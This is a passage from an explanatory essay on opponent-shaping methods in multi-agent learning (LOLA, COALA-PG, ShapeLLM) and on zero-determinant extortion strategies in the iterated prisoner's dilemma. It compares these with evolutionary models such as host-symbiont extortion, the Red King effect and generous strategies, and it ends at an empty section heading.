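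Exact POLA updates are usually too hard to compute, so the versions used in practice are only approximately independent of how the players represent their strategies. They also need many simulated games per update and have more settings to tune. POLA doesn't make the players' predictions consistent. COLA does, but that consistency depends on how the players represent their strategies. Zhao and colleagues suggested combining the two methods as future work.

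Advantage Alignment avoids some of these difficulties. According to Duque and colleagues, it works with more than two agents, continuous actions and partly hidden information. But its assumption about how rivals respond to their payoffs could also be wrong.

### Does anticipation itself escalate?

If LOLA beats naive learning, second-order LOLA might beat LOLA, and the learners would enter an arms race in how deeply they model each other. Foerster and colleagues tested this in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. These are the average payoffs per round, with the row player's first:

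| | Rival is naive | Rival uses LOLA | Rival uses second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

Switching from naive learning to LOLA raises a learner's score whichever of the three methods its rival uses. The gain is 0.71 points a round against a naive learner, 0.50 against LOLA and 0.32 against second-order LOLA. Switching from LOLA to second-order LOLA lowers the score against both simpler learners, from −1.28 to −1.46 against a naive learner and from −1.04 to −1.17 against LOLA.

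Second-order LOLA does worse against LOLA, even though it is the only learner in the table that models a LOLA rival correctly. The best-scoring pair is two LOLA learners, each of which models the other incorrectly. In the Tandem game this mutual error harmed both players, but here the two cooperate almost completely. So we can't tell whether a learner will do well from the accuracy of its model alone.

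The table is weak evidence that the escalation stops. It covers one game with exact payoffs and one step size, 0.5, and it leaves out the case where two second-order learners play each other. If each of them got more than −1.14, neither would gain by going back to LOLA, and second-order learning could persist once both sides had it. The step size could also matter a lot. Willi and colleagues found that LOLA and every other method they tested ended in mutual defection at a look-ahead rate of 0.03. At a rate of 1, the higher-order versions diverged.

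Learners can also escalate by lengthening their horizon instead of adding orders. This did help M-FOS against LOLA when M-FOS was trained with a genetic algorithm, so stopping at LOLA is risky if the rival can train over a longer run of updates. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that when both sides use M-FOS, they settle on something close to tit-for-tat. But a longer horizon on both sides can also hurt both learners, as it did for the pairs of LOLA agents that differentiated through 20 updates.

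### Selection has no model to get wrong

Natural selection can't produce this kind of arrogance. Suppose $x$ and $y$ were the traits of two evolving lineages, and each lineage's fitness were minus its Tandem loss. The canonical equation would then calculate each selection gradient with the rival's trait held constant. The lineages would come to rest at $x + y = 1$, with a total loss of zero. They would do better than two LOLA learners because neither selection gradient would include the benefit of making the rival back down.

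Differences in evolutionary speed would change each lineage's loss but not the total. If both traits started at zero and $x$ evolved four times as fast as $y$, $x$ would stop at 0.8 and $y$ at 0.2. The faster lineage would have a loss of −0.6 and the slower one a loss of 0.6. This process doesn't require either lineage to estimate the other's speed, whereas a LOLA learner has to assume how fast its opponent learns.

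Having no model of the rival also has disadvantages. Selection overshoots in matching pennies, where even a rough forecast would damp the cycle. In the stag hunt at $s = 1.8$, selection would also let an evenly split population slide towards hare. A lineage with no model of its rival can still be exploited by a rival that models it correctly, as the naive rider can be in the Tandem game.

The organisms selection produces can be misled, even though selection itself has no model. Their inherited responses fit the rivals their ancestors met, and a new kind of rival can exploit those responses, as the displaying actors did in Enquist and colleagues' simulation.

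Shapers that learn by trial and error are in a similar position. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained their language-model shapers separately against rivals with different starting habits. Rivals that began by mostly defecting needed a longer period of cooperation before the shaper could exploit them. The shapers learned this without a formula for how the rival updates, so errors in such a formula could not affect them. But a strategy learned against one kind of rival could fail against another, much as an inherited defence can fail against a parasite the host's ancestors never met.

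## Extorting a rival that only adapts

Press and Dyson found fixed strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma that let a player exploit an adapting rival without adapting at all. They called these strategies extortionate. Against such a strategy, the rival does best by cooperating in every round, even though the player keeps the larger share of the gains from cooperation.

### A fixed rate of exchange

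*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) uses the donation game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating gives the other player a benefit $b$ at a cost $c$ to the cooperator. If $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, each player gets 2 when both cooperate and 0 when both defect. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1.

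The extortion factor $\chi$ is the ratio of the extortioner's gain to the rival's, counting both gains from the payoff for mutual defection. The simplest strategy with a given factor never cooperates after the rival has defected, and cooperates after the rival has cooperated with probability

$$\frac{b + \chi c}{c + \chi b}$$

For a factor of 2, this probability is 5/7. If the rival cooperates in a share $y$ of the rounds, the extortioner cooperates in a share $5y/7$. The rival then earns $3 \times 5y/7 - y = 8y/7$ per round, and the extortioner earns $3y - 5y/7 = 16y/7$. The extortioner gets exactly twice as much regardless of how often, or in which rounds, the rival cooperates.

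Press and Dyson proved a more general result using determinants. Hilbe and colleagues have a shorter proof, which tracks how the extortioner's chance of cooperating changes from one round to the next. In the example, it changes like this:

| Outcome of the round | Extortioner's payoff | Rival's payoff | Change in the extortioner's chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 | from 1 to 5/7, or −2/7 |
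| Only the extortioner cooperates | −1 | 3 | from 1 to 0, or −1 |
| Only the rival cooperates | 3 | −1 | from 0 to 5/7, or +5/7 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | stays at 0 |

In every row, the change equals the extortioner's payoff minus twice the rival's, divided by 7. The same must therefore hold on average. If $u_n$ is the probability that the extortioner cooperates in round $n$, and $V^1_n$ and $V^2_n$ are the two expected payoffs in that round, then

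$$u_{n+1} - u_n = \frac{V^1_n - 2V^2_n}{7}$$

Now add this up over $N$ rounds. On the left, everything cancels except $u_{N+1} - u_1$, which lies between −1 and 1 because both terms are probabilities. Dividing by $N$ gives a limit on the average payoffs per round:

$$\left|\bar V^1 - 2\bar V^2\right| \le \frac{7}{N}$$

After 100 rounds, the extortioner's average is within 0.07 of twice the rival's, and in an endless game the difference disappears. This holds whatever strategy the rival uses, because the result depends only on the extortioner's own rule.

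The same proof works for any strategy whose change in cooperation equals $\alpha V^1 + \beta V^2 + \gamma$ after every outcome, for some fixed numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Such a strategy forces the long-run payoffs to satisfy

$$\alpha \bar V^1 + \beta \bar V^2 + \gamma = 0$$

Press and Dyson called these strategies zero-determinant because a determinant becomes zero in their proof. Tit-for-tat is one of them, with an extortion factor of 1, so it forces equal payoffs.

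If $\alpha$ is zero, the player's own payoff drops out of the equation and the rival's score is fixed. The player can set that score anywhere between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, but it can't fix its own score in the same way. Press and Dyson point out that a player who changed the setting from time to time could reward the rival for anything it chose, such as some property of the rival's last 1,000 moves. The rival would then evolve in a fitness landscape of the player's choosing. The player would have to change the setting slowly, because it takes many rounds to see what the rival is doing.

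### Why the rival gives in

In the example, any increase in the rival's rate of cooperation raises the rival's payoff by 8/7 of that increase. A naive learner therefore increases its cooperation until it cooperates in every round. It ends up with about 1.14 points a round, and the extortioner with about 2.29. The extortioner doesn't need to know the rival's learning rule or how fast it learns, both of which LOLA has to assume.

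Real learners usually adjust more than one number, so they could get stuck before reaching their highest possible score. Press and Dyson tested this with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an extortion factor of 5. The rival took small steps that raised its own score, and in ten runs they varied how easily each part of its strategy could change. Every run ended with the rival on 1.59, the highest score it could get, and the extortioner on 3.94, though they didn't prove that this always happens. They proved that a longer memory would not help the rival, because against a player who remembers only the last round, any strategy with a longer memory gives the same scores as some strategy that also remembers one round.

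The extortioner can demand only so much, because the rival must gain something from cooperating. With the same payoffs and a factor of 3, the extortioner gets 3.73 and the rival 1.91. As the factor grows, the extortioner's best score approaches 4.33, but the rival's falls towards the 1 point it would get from mutual defection, so the rival gains less and less by cooperating.

Press and Dyson contrast the "evolutionary" player, which only improves its own score, with a player that has a theory of mind, meaning that it credits its rival with a strategy the rival can change. A player with a theory of mind may see the extortioner's demand as an ultimatum. It can refuse to cooperate, which hurts both sides, in the hope that the extortioner will settle for less. An evolutionary player never does this, however good it is at finding improvements, because refusing lowers its score now.

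Refusing to be extorted works only if the extortioner is watching and might change its strategy in response. If the extortioner has fixed its strategy and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch", a rival with a theory of mind does no better than one without. So the extortioner's power comes from committing to its strategy as well as from the strategy itself.

The commitment matters because the extortioner can gain in the short term by breaking it. Let $r$ be its probability of cooperating after the rival cooperates, which was 5/7 above. The extortioner's payoff is $(3 - r)y$, so reducing $r$ always brings an immediate gain. The rival's payoff is $(3r - 1)y$, so once $r$ is below 1/3, the rival does better by defecting. An extortioner that followed its own gradient would keep reducing $r$ past 1/3 and lose the cooperation its payoff depends on.

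### Learners that discover extortion

Press and Dyson derived their strategies with algebra, but agents can also learn extortion through training. Meulemans and colleagues trained learning-aware agents against naive learners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and the agents learned to extort their opponents even when the agents started out always defecting. They also froze the strategy of a LOLA agent that had looked 20 updates ahead and trained a new naive learner against it, which ended up cooperating on unfair terms.

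An agent can be extorted even if its parameters never change. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* trained an agent against randomly chosen strategies that remembered only the previous round. The agent learned to identify its opponent's strategy during a 100-round game and switch to the best reply. The paper then froze this agent's parameters and trained new agents against it. Mutual cooperation scored 1 point a round and mutual defection scored 0.

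A new agent trained with one method scored about 0.9 points a round, slightly less than a fair cooperator would have but more than its rival. An agent trained with a second method scored about 1.25, more than mutual cooperation would have given it. The two scores aren't directly comparable because each agent faced a different frozen rival, and the second rival may have been easier to exploit. The second agent's play was also irregular, which suggests a more complicated strategy than steady extortion.

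The frozen agent could identify its rival's strategy, but this didn't protect it from extortion. It took that strategy as given and looked for the best reply, which is what extortion relies on. Press and Dyson's "evolutionary" player therefore doesn't have to be simple. It may model its rival, as long as it doesn't consider that refusing to be extorted might change the rival's behaviour.

The language-model shaper that finished with 3.96 points to its rival's 0.10 went beyond extortion in Press and Dyson's sense. Garcia Segura and colleagues, who call their method ShapeLLM, note that no extortion strategy could have scored so highly. With the payoffs used for ShapeLLM, Press and Dyson's formula gives an extortioner at most 3.67 points and leaves the rival with at least 1. The shaper ended up defecting almost all the time while its rival almost always cooperated.

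This result is harder to sustain than extortion because the rival would immediately gain from defecting. The rival may have kept cooperating because a learner that is nearly certain of its choice hardly responds to payoffs. The scores also come from games played after training, when neither side was still learning. The shaper did about equally well against rivals that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% and 25% of the time, which finished with 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07 points respectively.

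Exploitation was on firmer ground in Chicken, where each driver either swerves or goes straight:

| | Rival swerves | Rival goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Go straight** | 3, 1 | −5, −5 |

In each run, a pair of naive learners settled on one player swerving and the other going straight. Either player could come out ahead, and both averaged 2.00 over all runs. When a shaper played a naive learner, the shaper got 2.98 and its rival got 1.01. The rival had no reason to stop swerving, because the two would have crashed if it had also gone straight.

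The researchers also checked whether extra information could explain the result in Chicken. They let an ordinary learner see a tally of the current episode, and its advantage depended on the rival's starting habits. It averaged 2.60 to the first rival's 1.38, but got 1.00 to the rival's 3.00 when the rival started with different habits. The first result looks like shaping, but a shaper still got close to 3 against the second rival.

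### When the exploited side gains

The extorted rival in the worked example gets 1.14 points a round, compared with nothing under mutual defection. Whether extortion leaves it worse off depends on what would have happened otherwise. Two naive learners would probably have ended up defecting, so the rival does better against the extortioner than against another naive learner. Naive learners also scored higher against LOLA than against each other.

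Meulemans and colleagues found something similar in a richer game, a simplified version of CleanUp. Two players collect apples, which grow more slowly as a nearby river becomes polluted. Either player can stop to clean the river, which benefits both, or "zap" the other to freeze it for a while. Agents trained with COALA-PG got their naive partners to do more of the cleaning and less zapping. The naive partners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained with the other methods, because there were more apples to collect. The comparison doesn't include a pair of naive learners, so it doesn't show that naive learners do better with a shaper than with each other.

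Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's own reward to see whether it would still exploit its rival. They raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 3 to 6 and left the rival's payoffs alone. Two naive learners with these payoffs still defected and got 1 point each. A shaper brought about cooperation, averaging 5.88 points to the rival's 2.86. The rival was the same kind of learner as in the original game, so its score depended on which of its behaviours earned the shaper the most points.

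In the original game, the rival scored less than it could have guaranteed itself, so it was worse off by any of these comparisons. A fixed extortion strategy can't keep a rival below that guaranteed score if the rival keeps improving its score, because the rival can always return to defecting.

### Why extortion fails within one population

Natural selection could produce an extortion strategy by chance, but it is unlikely to last. If it spreads, its carriers meet each other more often. In the worked example, each of two extortioners must earn twice as much as the other, which is possible only if both earn nothing. Each one's chance of cooperating is 5/7 of the other's chance in the previous round. Even if both start by cooperating, that chance falls to about 3% after ten rounds.

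*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2013) shows that extortion is never evolutionarily stable. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, no rare alternative can spread. When everyone extorts, each player gets the payoff for mutual defection, but a mutant that gives in to the extortioners' demands gets more.

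Suppose a population contains only extortioners with a factor of 2 and players that always cooperate. An extortioner earns 16/7 against a cooperator, slightly more than the 2 that cooperators earn from each other, so extortioners spread while they are rare. They stop spreading at a fifth of the population, where both types average about 1.83. Players that always defect can then invade because they average 2.4, earning 3 from each cooperator and nothing from the extortioners.

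Adami and Hintze also simulated strategies that fix the rival's score. The one they studied most holds every rival to 2 points a round when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. They matched it against Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. The score-setting strategy gets about 2.45 points a round against Pavlov, so it wins every match. But it gets only 2 against its own kind, while two Pavlov players get 3 each. Pavlov drove it to extinction from every starting mix that Adami and Hintze tried.

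The score-setting strategy could survive if its carriers recognised each other and cooperated among themselves. Adami and Hintze calculated that, against players that always defect, such a strategy would take over if it started with more than 20% of the population. If its opponents could also recognise and cooperate with their own kind, it would need more than 69%. Other players could evolve to imitate the signal that carriers use to recognise each other, so recognition only moves the arms race to a different trait.

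Whether extortion lasts also depends on population size. In a population of two, a strategy only has to outscore the other player, which extortion is designed to do. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, found that extortion can persist in very small populations but becomes unstable as they grow. In the 2012 simulations, selection stopped favouring it in populations of more than about ten. Extortioners can still help a larger population move from defection to cooperation, but they don't remain common afterwards.

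These problems don't arise for a trained shaper whose rivals are always naive learners, because it never plays against copies of itself. Within a single species, natural selection doesn't prevent such encounters.

### A slow host and its fast symbionts

If the players belong to different species, extortioners never play against their own kind. But once one species has evolved to cooperate, members of the other still gain by defecting instead of reciprocating, so extortion should give way to mutual defection.

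In their 2012 paper, Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the symbionts living inside them to see whether different rates of evolution could prevent this collapse. Each of the 80 hosts had its own 25 symbionts, playing the donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. A symbiont's offspring stayed in the same host, while a newborn host got its symbionts from other hosts. All hosts and symbionts started by cooperating unconditionally, and the simulations ran for 1,000 host generations.

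When both species evolved at the same rate, both ended up defecting. When the symbionts evolved 500 times as fast, they gained at first by defecting. But over many generations the hosts evolved extortion strategies that left the symbionts worse off if they defected, and the hosts ended up with more than 90% of the surplus from cooperation. Hilbe and colleagues illustrate each case with one typical run, so the 90% figure comes from one set of conditions and may not hold in general.

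The formulas from the worked example help explain this. Suppose the symbionts adapt completely to their host within its lifetime. If the host reciprocates with a probability $r$ above 1/3, they cooperate and the host earns $3 - r$. Below 1/3, they defect and the host earns almost nothing. Selection therefore favours less generous hosts, but only until $r$ is just above 1/3. A host that takes 90% of the surplus has an extortion factor of 9 and an $r$ of 3/7. It earns about 2.57 a round and its symbionts earn about 0.29, but the symbionts still do best by cooperating.

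If the symbionts evolve as slowly as the hosts, a host that stops reciprocating keeps its cooperative symbionts for most of its life. It outcompetes more generous hosts, and its descendants spread before the symbionts respond.

This works much like the outer loop used to train shapers. The symbionts adapt inside each host, and selection among hosts depends on how well each host's strategy does over the course of that adaptation. A host that provokes its symbionts into defecting bears the consequences itself, and newborn hosts start with symbionts that have adapted to other hosts. Under these conditions, selection can find extortion without a forecast, just as the genetic algorithm in M-FOS did.

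According to Hilbe and colleagues, extortion can evolve only if the players come from different populations that evolve at different rates. The calculation suggests that it also helps if each host has its own symbionts. If all hosts shared one pool, a host that stopped reciprocating would still benefit from cooperation that the other hosts had encouraged. In this simple version of the game, selection would then push $r$ below 1/3 however slowly the hosts evolved.

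### The Red King effect

Extortion by slow hosts is one case in which evolving more slowly can be an advantage. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) argued in *The Red King Effect* that slower evolution also tends to be an advantage in mutualisms, relationships between species that benefit both. In their model, the slower species was likely to get the larger share of the benefits, and population structure increased its advantage. Biologists had long assumed that faster evolution is an advantage, because a lineage that adapts sooner can stay ahead of its rivals.

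The snowdrift game shows how slowness can help. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Suppose clearing it gives each of them 3 points, whoever does the work, and digging takes 1 point from a driver who digs alone, or half a point from each if both dig. Each driver would rather dig than stay stuck, but would prefer to let the other do it.

The drivers could also come from two species. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) gives a formula for when digging is worthwhile. With these payoffs, it is worthwhile as long as less than 80% of the other species digs. Evolution then has two stable outcomes. In each, one species does all the digging and gets 2 points, while the other does none and gets 3.

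Suppose one species evolves so fast that it adapts before the other has changed noticeably. If less than 80% of the slow species digs at the start, members of the fast species do better by digging, and the fast species soon evolves to dig. Members of the slow species then do best by not digging, and eventually none of them dig. If every starting share of diggers in the slow species is equally likely, the slow species gets the better outcome 80% of the time.

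Which species has the advantage depends on the payoffs. If digging costs 2.5 points instead of 1, it is worthwhile only while less than about 29% of the other species digs. The slow species then gets the better outcome only 29% of the time. Otherwise, the fast species stops digging first and leaves the slow one to dig. With a benefit of 3, the advantage shifts from the slow species to the fast one once the cost rises above 2.

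When the faster-evolving species gets more, biologists call the result a Red Queen effect, though the term is also used more broadly for continuing coevolution. Gao and colleagues found several changes that switch the advantage between the faster and slower species in games played by groups. In one case, a species that evolved at an eighth of its partner's rate got the smaller share, but it got the larger share when they added a large enough reward for joint cooperation.

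The outcome also depends on the number of partners. A single slow host did better when it dealt with several fast symbionts, but the fast symbionts could do better when many hosts dealt with many symbionts, as plants do with the fungi on their roots. Uneven rewards or numbers of partners could also produce an uneven split between species that evolved at the same rate, so relative rates of evolution are not enough to predict which species will benefit more.

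The Red King effect also seems to require some shared interest. McLean and colleagues cite later theoretical work predicting that faster evolution is always an advantage when a symbiosis is antagonistic. This makes sense in a game like matching pennies, where hosts that commit to one type only become an easier target for a parasite that can match them. Their commitment can't force the parasite to compromise, because no compromise would benefit it more than winning.

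### Slowness in place of foresight

A slowly evolving species can influence a faster one because the faster one has to adapt to whatever the slow one is doing. Press and Dyson's extortioner gets the same advantage by keeping its strategy fixed. Once their behaviour is set, neither the slow species nor the extortioner has to forecast its rival's next step.

Slowness gives a species some of the bargaining power that foresight would, but little of the flexibility, because the species can't choose which behaviour to commit to. In the snowdrift game with a cost of 1, a slow species that starts with 90% of its members digging will lose out, because the fast species stops digging before the slow one can respond. A shaper trained over many restarts could learn to begin by refusing to dig. A slow species also can't lower its demands in response to a refusal, or lead its rival into cooperation and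 then defect at the end, as COALA-PG agents did.

Slowness may also have contributed to some results attributed to shaping. In Chicken, ShapeLLM's shaper updated once for every five updates by its rival, at a tenth of the learning rate. Chicken resembles the snowdrift game, because swerving is the better choice as long as the other driver swerves less than about 86% of the time. An ordinary learner that changed slowly enough could therefore often get a fast rival to swerve. The control learner with the extra tally learned at the ordinary pace, so comparing the shaper with it doesn't rule out an effect of slowness.

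In the prisoner's dilemma, slowness is a less likely explanation. Defecting scores higher than cooperating in every round, whatever the other player does, so making an ordinary learner slower would not by itself give its rival a reason to cooperate. The shaper had to learn to make cooperation more rewarding for its rival, at least for a while. Testing a slow ordinary learner in both games would help separate the effect of slowness from the effect of shaping.

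The biological evidence is even weaker, because the studies of extortion between species and of the Red King effect described here are theoretical, and none tests its predictions in living organisms. Gao and colleagues cite real partnerships that seem to fit their model. In lichens and in partnerships between invertebrates and algae, the slower-evolving partner appears to be dominant, whereas some fast-evolving fungi that live inside grasses seem to reduce their hosts' sexual reproduction. But these examples were known before the model, and a model in which either the slower or the faster partner can gain the advantage will fit most of them.

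A stronger test would have to measure both partners' benefits on a common scale, which is difficult when one provides shelter and the other provides food. It would also have to show that changing a partner's rate of evolution changes its share of the benefits. Evidence that hosts punish uncooperative partners, as legumes do with bacteria that fail to supply nitrogen, isn't enough, because a host playing tit-for-tat would also punish them but would split the benefits evenly.

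This would be easiest to test in microbes. Researchers could let one partner evolve freely while regularly replacing the other with its frozen ancestors, so that it evolved more slowly or not at all. A rise in the slowed partner's share would support the Red King effect. To show extortion as well, the researchers would need to find that the slowed partner rewarded cooperation just enough to keep it worthwhile.

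## Cooperation from mutual shaping and from evolved reciprocity

Extortion fails within a single population because extortioners gain nothing from each other. Learners that try to extort each other can do better, since each can make concessions and still earn more than it would from mutual defection. Natural selection can also produce such concessions. The two processes differ more in how extortion starts.

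### LOLA's original result

Foerster and colleagues found that LOLA agents with exact gradients played tit-for-tat 81% of the time and averaged −1.06 a round, while pairs of naive learners played it 20.8% of the time and averaged −1.98.

The 20.8% probably includes some behavior from players that always defect, since they respond to a defection just as tit-for-tat does. It doesn't mean that a fifth of naive pairs cooperated, because their average payoff would then have been about −1.79.

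According to *AI Finds A Way*, the appearance of tit-for-tat surprised the researchers. Some earlier methods had built reciprocity in, for example by training one cooperative and one defecting strategy and then switching between them. The LOLA rule doesn't explicitly include reciprocity or fairness. Each agent tries to profit from a rival it assumes is naive, so it's easy to see why it would start rewarding cooperation, but harder to see why it would settle for an even split.

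### How two extortioners can come to cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues offer a two-part explanation. Naive learners give in to extortion, so an agent that always defects has a reason to start extorting them. When two extortioners meet, each does better by cooperating more. To test the second part, the researchers took agents that had learned to extort naive learners and trained them against each other, and both became cooperative.

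This experiment used the payoffs of a donation game, in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. An extortioner with a factor of 2 then cooperates with probability 4/5 after its rival cooperates, and never after its rival defects, so two such players end up defecting and earn nothing.

If one player begins to forgive 10% of defections, it cooperates in about 23% of rounds and its rival in about 18%, so it earns 0.14 points a round and its rival earns 0.27. The forgiving player earns less than its rival but more than the zero it earned before, so a learner that follows its own payoff will start to forgive. The rival has the same incentive. If both forgive 10% of defections, each cooperates in a third of rounds and earns 0.33 points a round. If both also start to return every cooperation, they end up cooperating in every round and each earns 1 point a round.

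Too much forgiveness can also undermine cooperation. With these payoffs, cooperating is worthwhile only if it raises the rival's chance of cooperating next by more than 0.5. If two players forgive more and more defections, that increase could fall below 0.5, making defection the better choice again. Including naive learners in the training pool counteracts this, because an agent that forgives everything gives them no reason to cooperate.

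### Taking the naive learners away

If this account is right, learning-aware agents should need naive partners to learn to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues tested this by training learning-aware agents with and without naive learners in the pool, and found that they came to cooperate with each other only when naive learners were included. Otherwise, they kept defecting against each other.

Each agent in the second pool played only rivals whose strategies stayed fixed during the games used for its update. Its gradient therefore did not reflect that defecting makes others less cooperative later, or that reciprocating makes them more cooperative. Naive learners change their strategies during those games, so an agent that plays them can learn both effects.

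Naive learners also stop mutual defection from being an equilibrium. An agent that always defects can gain by sometimes cooperating after a round in which it defected and its rival cooperated, because this rewards naive rivals for trying cooperation. Agents that began with a 1% chance of cooperating in every situation escaped mutual defection. They soon learned to shape naive learners but took longer to start cooperating in the opening round, and they cooperated fully with each other only after that.

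Strict tit-for-tat wasn't an equilibrium in the mixed pool either, because a slightly different strategy gets naive learners to cooperate sooner. Agents that started with tit-for-tat moved away from it but cooperated fully with each other.

These tests used exact payoffs and strategies described by five numbers. The researchers then trained neural networks with COALA-PG, which learns from play. The agents met naive learners in three quarters of their training games and had to work out what kind of rival they faced. They cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners, but failed to cooperate when the researchers removed the naive learners from the pool. The same networks defected when trained with the M-FOS rule, so a mixed pool doesn't help if the update gives too little weight to the rival's later behaviour.

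In CleanUp, a game with apples and a polluted river, COALA-PG agents from a mixed pool shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less than agents trained with the other model-free methods. They also zapped less than COALA-PG agents paired only with naive learners, which suggests that they restrained each other.

Cooperation among the learning-aware agents depended on their regularly meeting naive learners, which they exploited. Pairs of LOLA agents seem to be an exception, since they cooperate without any naive learners present.

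### Why a longer look-ahead can prevent cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues answer that each LOLA agent imagines a naive learner that starts from its rival's present strategy. After one or two imagined updates, this learner still plays much like the real rival, so the agent has reasons both to shape it and to cooperate with it. After 20 updates, the imagined learner plays very differently from the real rival. The agent is then optimising against a player that has already given in, and has reason only to extort it.

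This fits the earlier finding that pairs of LOLA agents stopped cooperating when they looked 20 updates ahead. The researchers also tried to fix this by adding the ordinary naive gradient, calculated against the rival's actual strategy, and this improved the scores of agents with a long look-ahead. The improvement supports the explanation, but the fix isn't a general method because the researchers chose a different mixture for each length of look-ahead.

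Oddly, short-sightedness helps in both cases. Some partners in the mixed pool are short-sighted, and the update here includes a short-sighted, or naive, term that keeps the agent responsive to its actual rival.

### Partners that adapt during the game

In 2026, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues tried to get the same result without separate naive learners, in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents played half of their 100-round games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating. The agents were not told which kind of rival they faced, so they had to infer its strategy from its moves.

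The researchers trained some agents with A2C, a standard policy gradient method, and others with Predictive Policy Improvement, which trains a network to predict how a game will continue and then favours the actions with the best predicted results. Agents trained with either method learned to cooperate with each other.

Weis and colleagues then removed parts of the set-up. In one version, they told each agent which fixed strategy it faced, or that its rival was another learner. In another, they removed the fixed strategies, so each agent trained only against one other learner. Both changes led to mutual defection.

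Their explanation is that an agent that has to identify its rival learns to adjust its play during the game. Other agents can exploit this adjustment, much as they exploit a naive learner's updates. An agent that already knows its rival, or only ever meets one kind, has no need to adjust, so others cannot shape its play. Each agent in the full pool therefore both adapts within a game and learns to shape others over many games.

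The team also built up the mechanism in stages. First, they trained an agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to find the best reply during a game. A new agent then learned to extort it, as described earlier. Finally, they gave two agents such extortion strategies and trained them against each other. Within a game, each agent's extortion pushed the other to cooperate more, and the updates between games reinforced the change.

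That last stage is the least well supported. A2C pairs also moved towards cooperation at first, but with some random seeds they later returned to defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. A2C agents cooperated in the full pool, so the fixed strategies may help sustain cooperation as well as start it. The evidence also comes from a single game.

Cooperation may not require shaping at all. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) found that ordinary gradient learners can avoid mutual defection if they belong to a population in which learning rates vary and everyone updates against everyone else. Isolated pairs of the same learners still defect. None of these learners anticipates its rivals' adaptation, so cooperation in a varied population isn't by itself a sign of shaping. However, when Weis and colleagues labelled the rivals, the agents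 defected even though the population was still varied, which suggests that variety alone doesn't explain the cooperation in their experiments.

### Catalysts in an evolving population

Cooperators also have difficulty spreading through an evolving population of defectors. One example is the strategy Pavlov, which biologists usually call win-stay, lose-shift because it changes its move only after a bad payoff. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, two such players earn 2 points each per round. Against a constant defector, win-stay, lose-shift cooperates every other round, so it loses an average of 0.5 points per round while the defector earns 1.5. It therefore outscores defectors only when it makes up more than half of the population, and a single mutant's descendants are unlikely to reach that share.

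In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, defectors were much more common over the long run than win-stay, lose-shift players when no other strategies were available. Adding either tit-for-tat or extortioners shifted the balance towards win-stay, lose-shift. In a long game, tit-for-tat players and extortioners earn nothing from defectors and give nothing to them, so selection doesn't stop these two strategies from becoming common by chance.

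Win-stay, lose-shift can spread once extortioners have replaced the defectors. Against an extortioner with an extortion factor of 2, it earns 0.42 points a round and the extortioner earns 0.84. But extortioners earn nothing from each other, so in a large population even a single mutant playing win-stay, lose-shift does better than the extortioners. In a population of three or fewer, the mutant does no better than the extortioners because they outscore it in each match.

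Win-stay, lose-shift also outperforms tit-for-tat, partly because it recovers from mistakes instead of getting stuck in retaliation. After one mistaken defection, two win-stay, lose-shift players both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation.

Hilbe and colleagues therefore call tit-for-tat and extortion catalysts for cooperation. The result also depends on the payoffs. A defector among win-stay, lose-shift players averages half the benefit per round, so it can invade unless the benefit is more than twice the cost.

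### Generosity and population size

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked at the zero-determinant strategies that earlier work on extortion had mostly passed over. An extortioner ties both players' gains to the payoff for mutual defection. A generous strategy ties both players' losses to the payoff for mutual cooperation, which is $R$ here:

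$$R - V_{\text{rival}} = g\,(R - V_{\text{own}})$$

The number $g$ lies between 0 and 1. If both players always cooperate, neither falls short of $R$. Otherwise the generous player falls further short than its rival.

With a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and a $g$ of 0.6, a generous player cooperates in 22% of rounds against a constant defector. It loses 0.22 a round, and the defector earns 0.67. But generous players earn 2 a round from each other, so a lone defector among them outscores every opponent yet has the lowest average payoff in the population.

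Stewart and Plotkin proved that a strategy of this kind resists replacement by any other strategy if

$$g \ge \frac{N+1}{2N-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of individuals in the population. "Resists" here means that selection never favours the replacement, though chance can still bring it about. The proof assumes that payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction.

| Population size | Smallest $g$ that resists replacement | Largest loss relative to the rival's |
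|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.25 times |
| 10 | 0.58 | 1.73 times |
| 100 | 0.51 | 1.97 times |
| Very large | 0.50 | 2 times |

Larger populations allow more generosity, because losing to one rival has less effect on how a player compares with everyone else. In a population of two, no generous strategy meets the condition.

In simulations with 100 individuals, populations that began with extortion and could use only zero-determinant strategies evolved towards generosity. When populations could use any strategy that remembers one round, all but the very small ones spent more than 100 times as long near the resistant generous strategies as chance alone would predict. In very small populations, generous strategies were almost absent.

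Stewart and Plotkin also found a strategy that can replace win-stay, lose-shift, although their populations still spent a lot of time near it. Which cooperative strategy does best depends on population size, the mutation rate and the strategies available.

 

### Where the two routes differ

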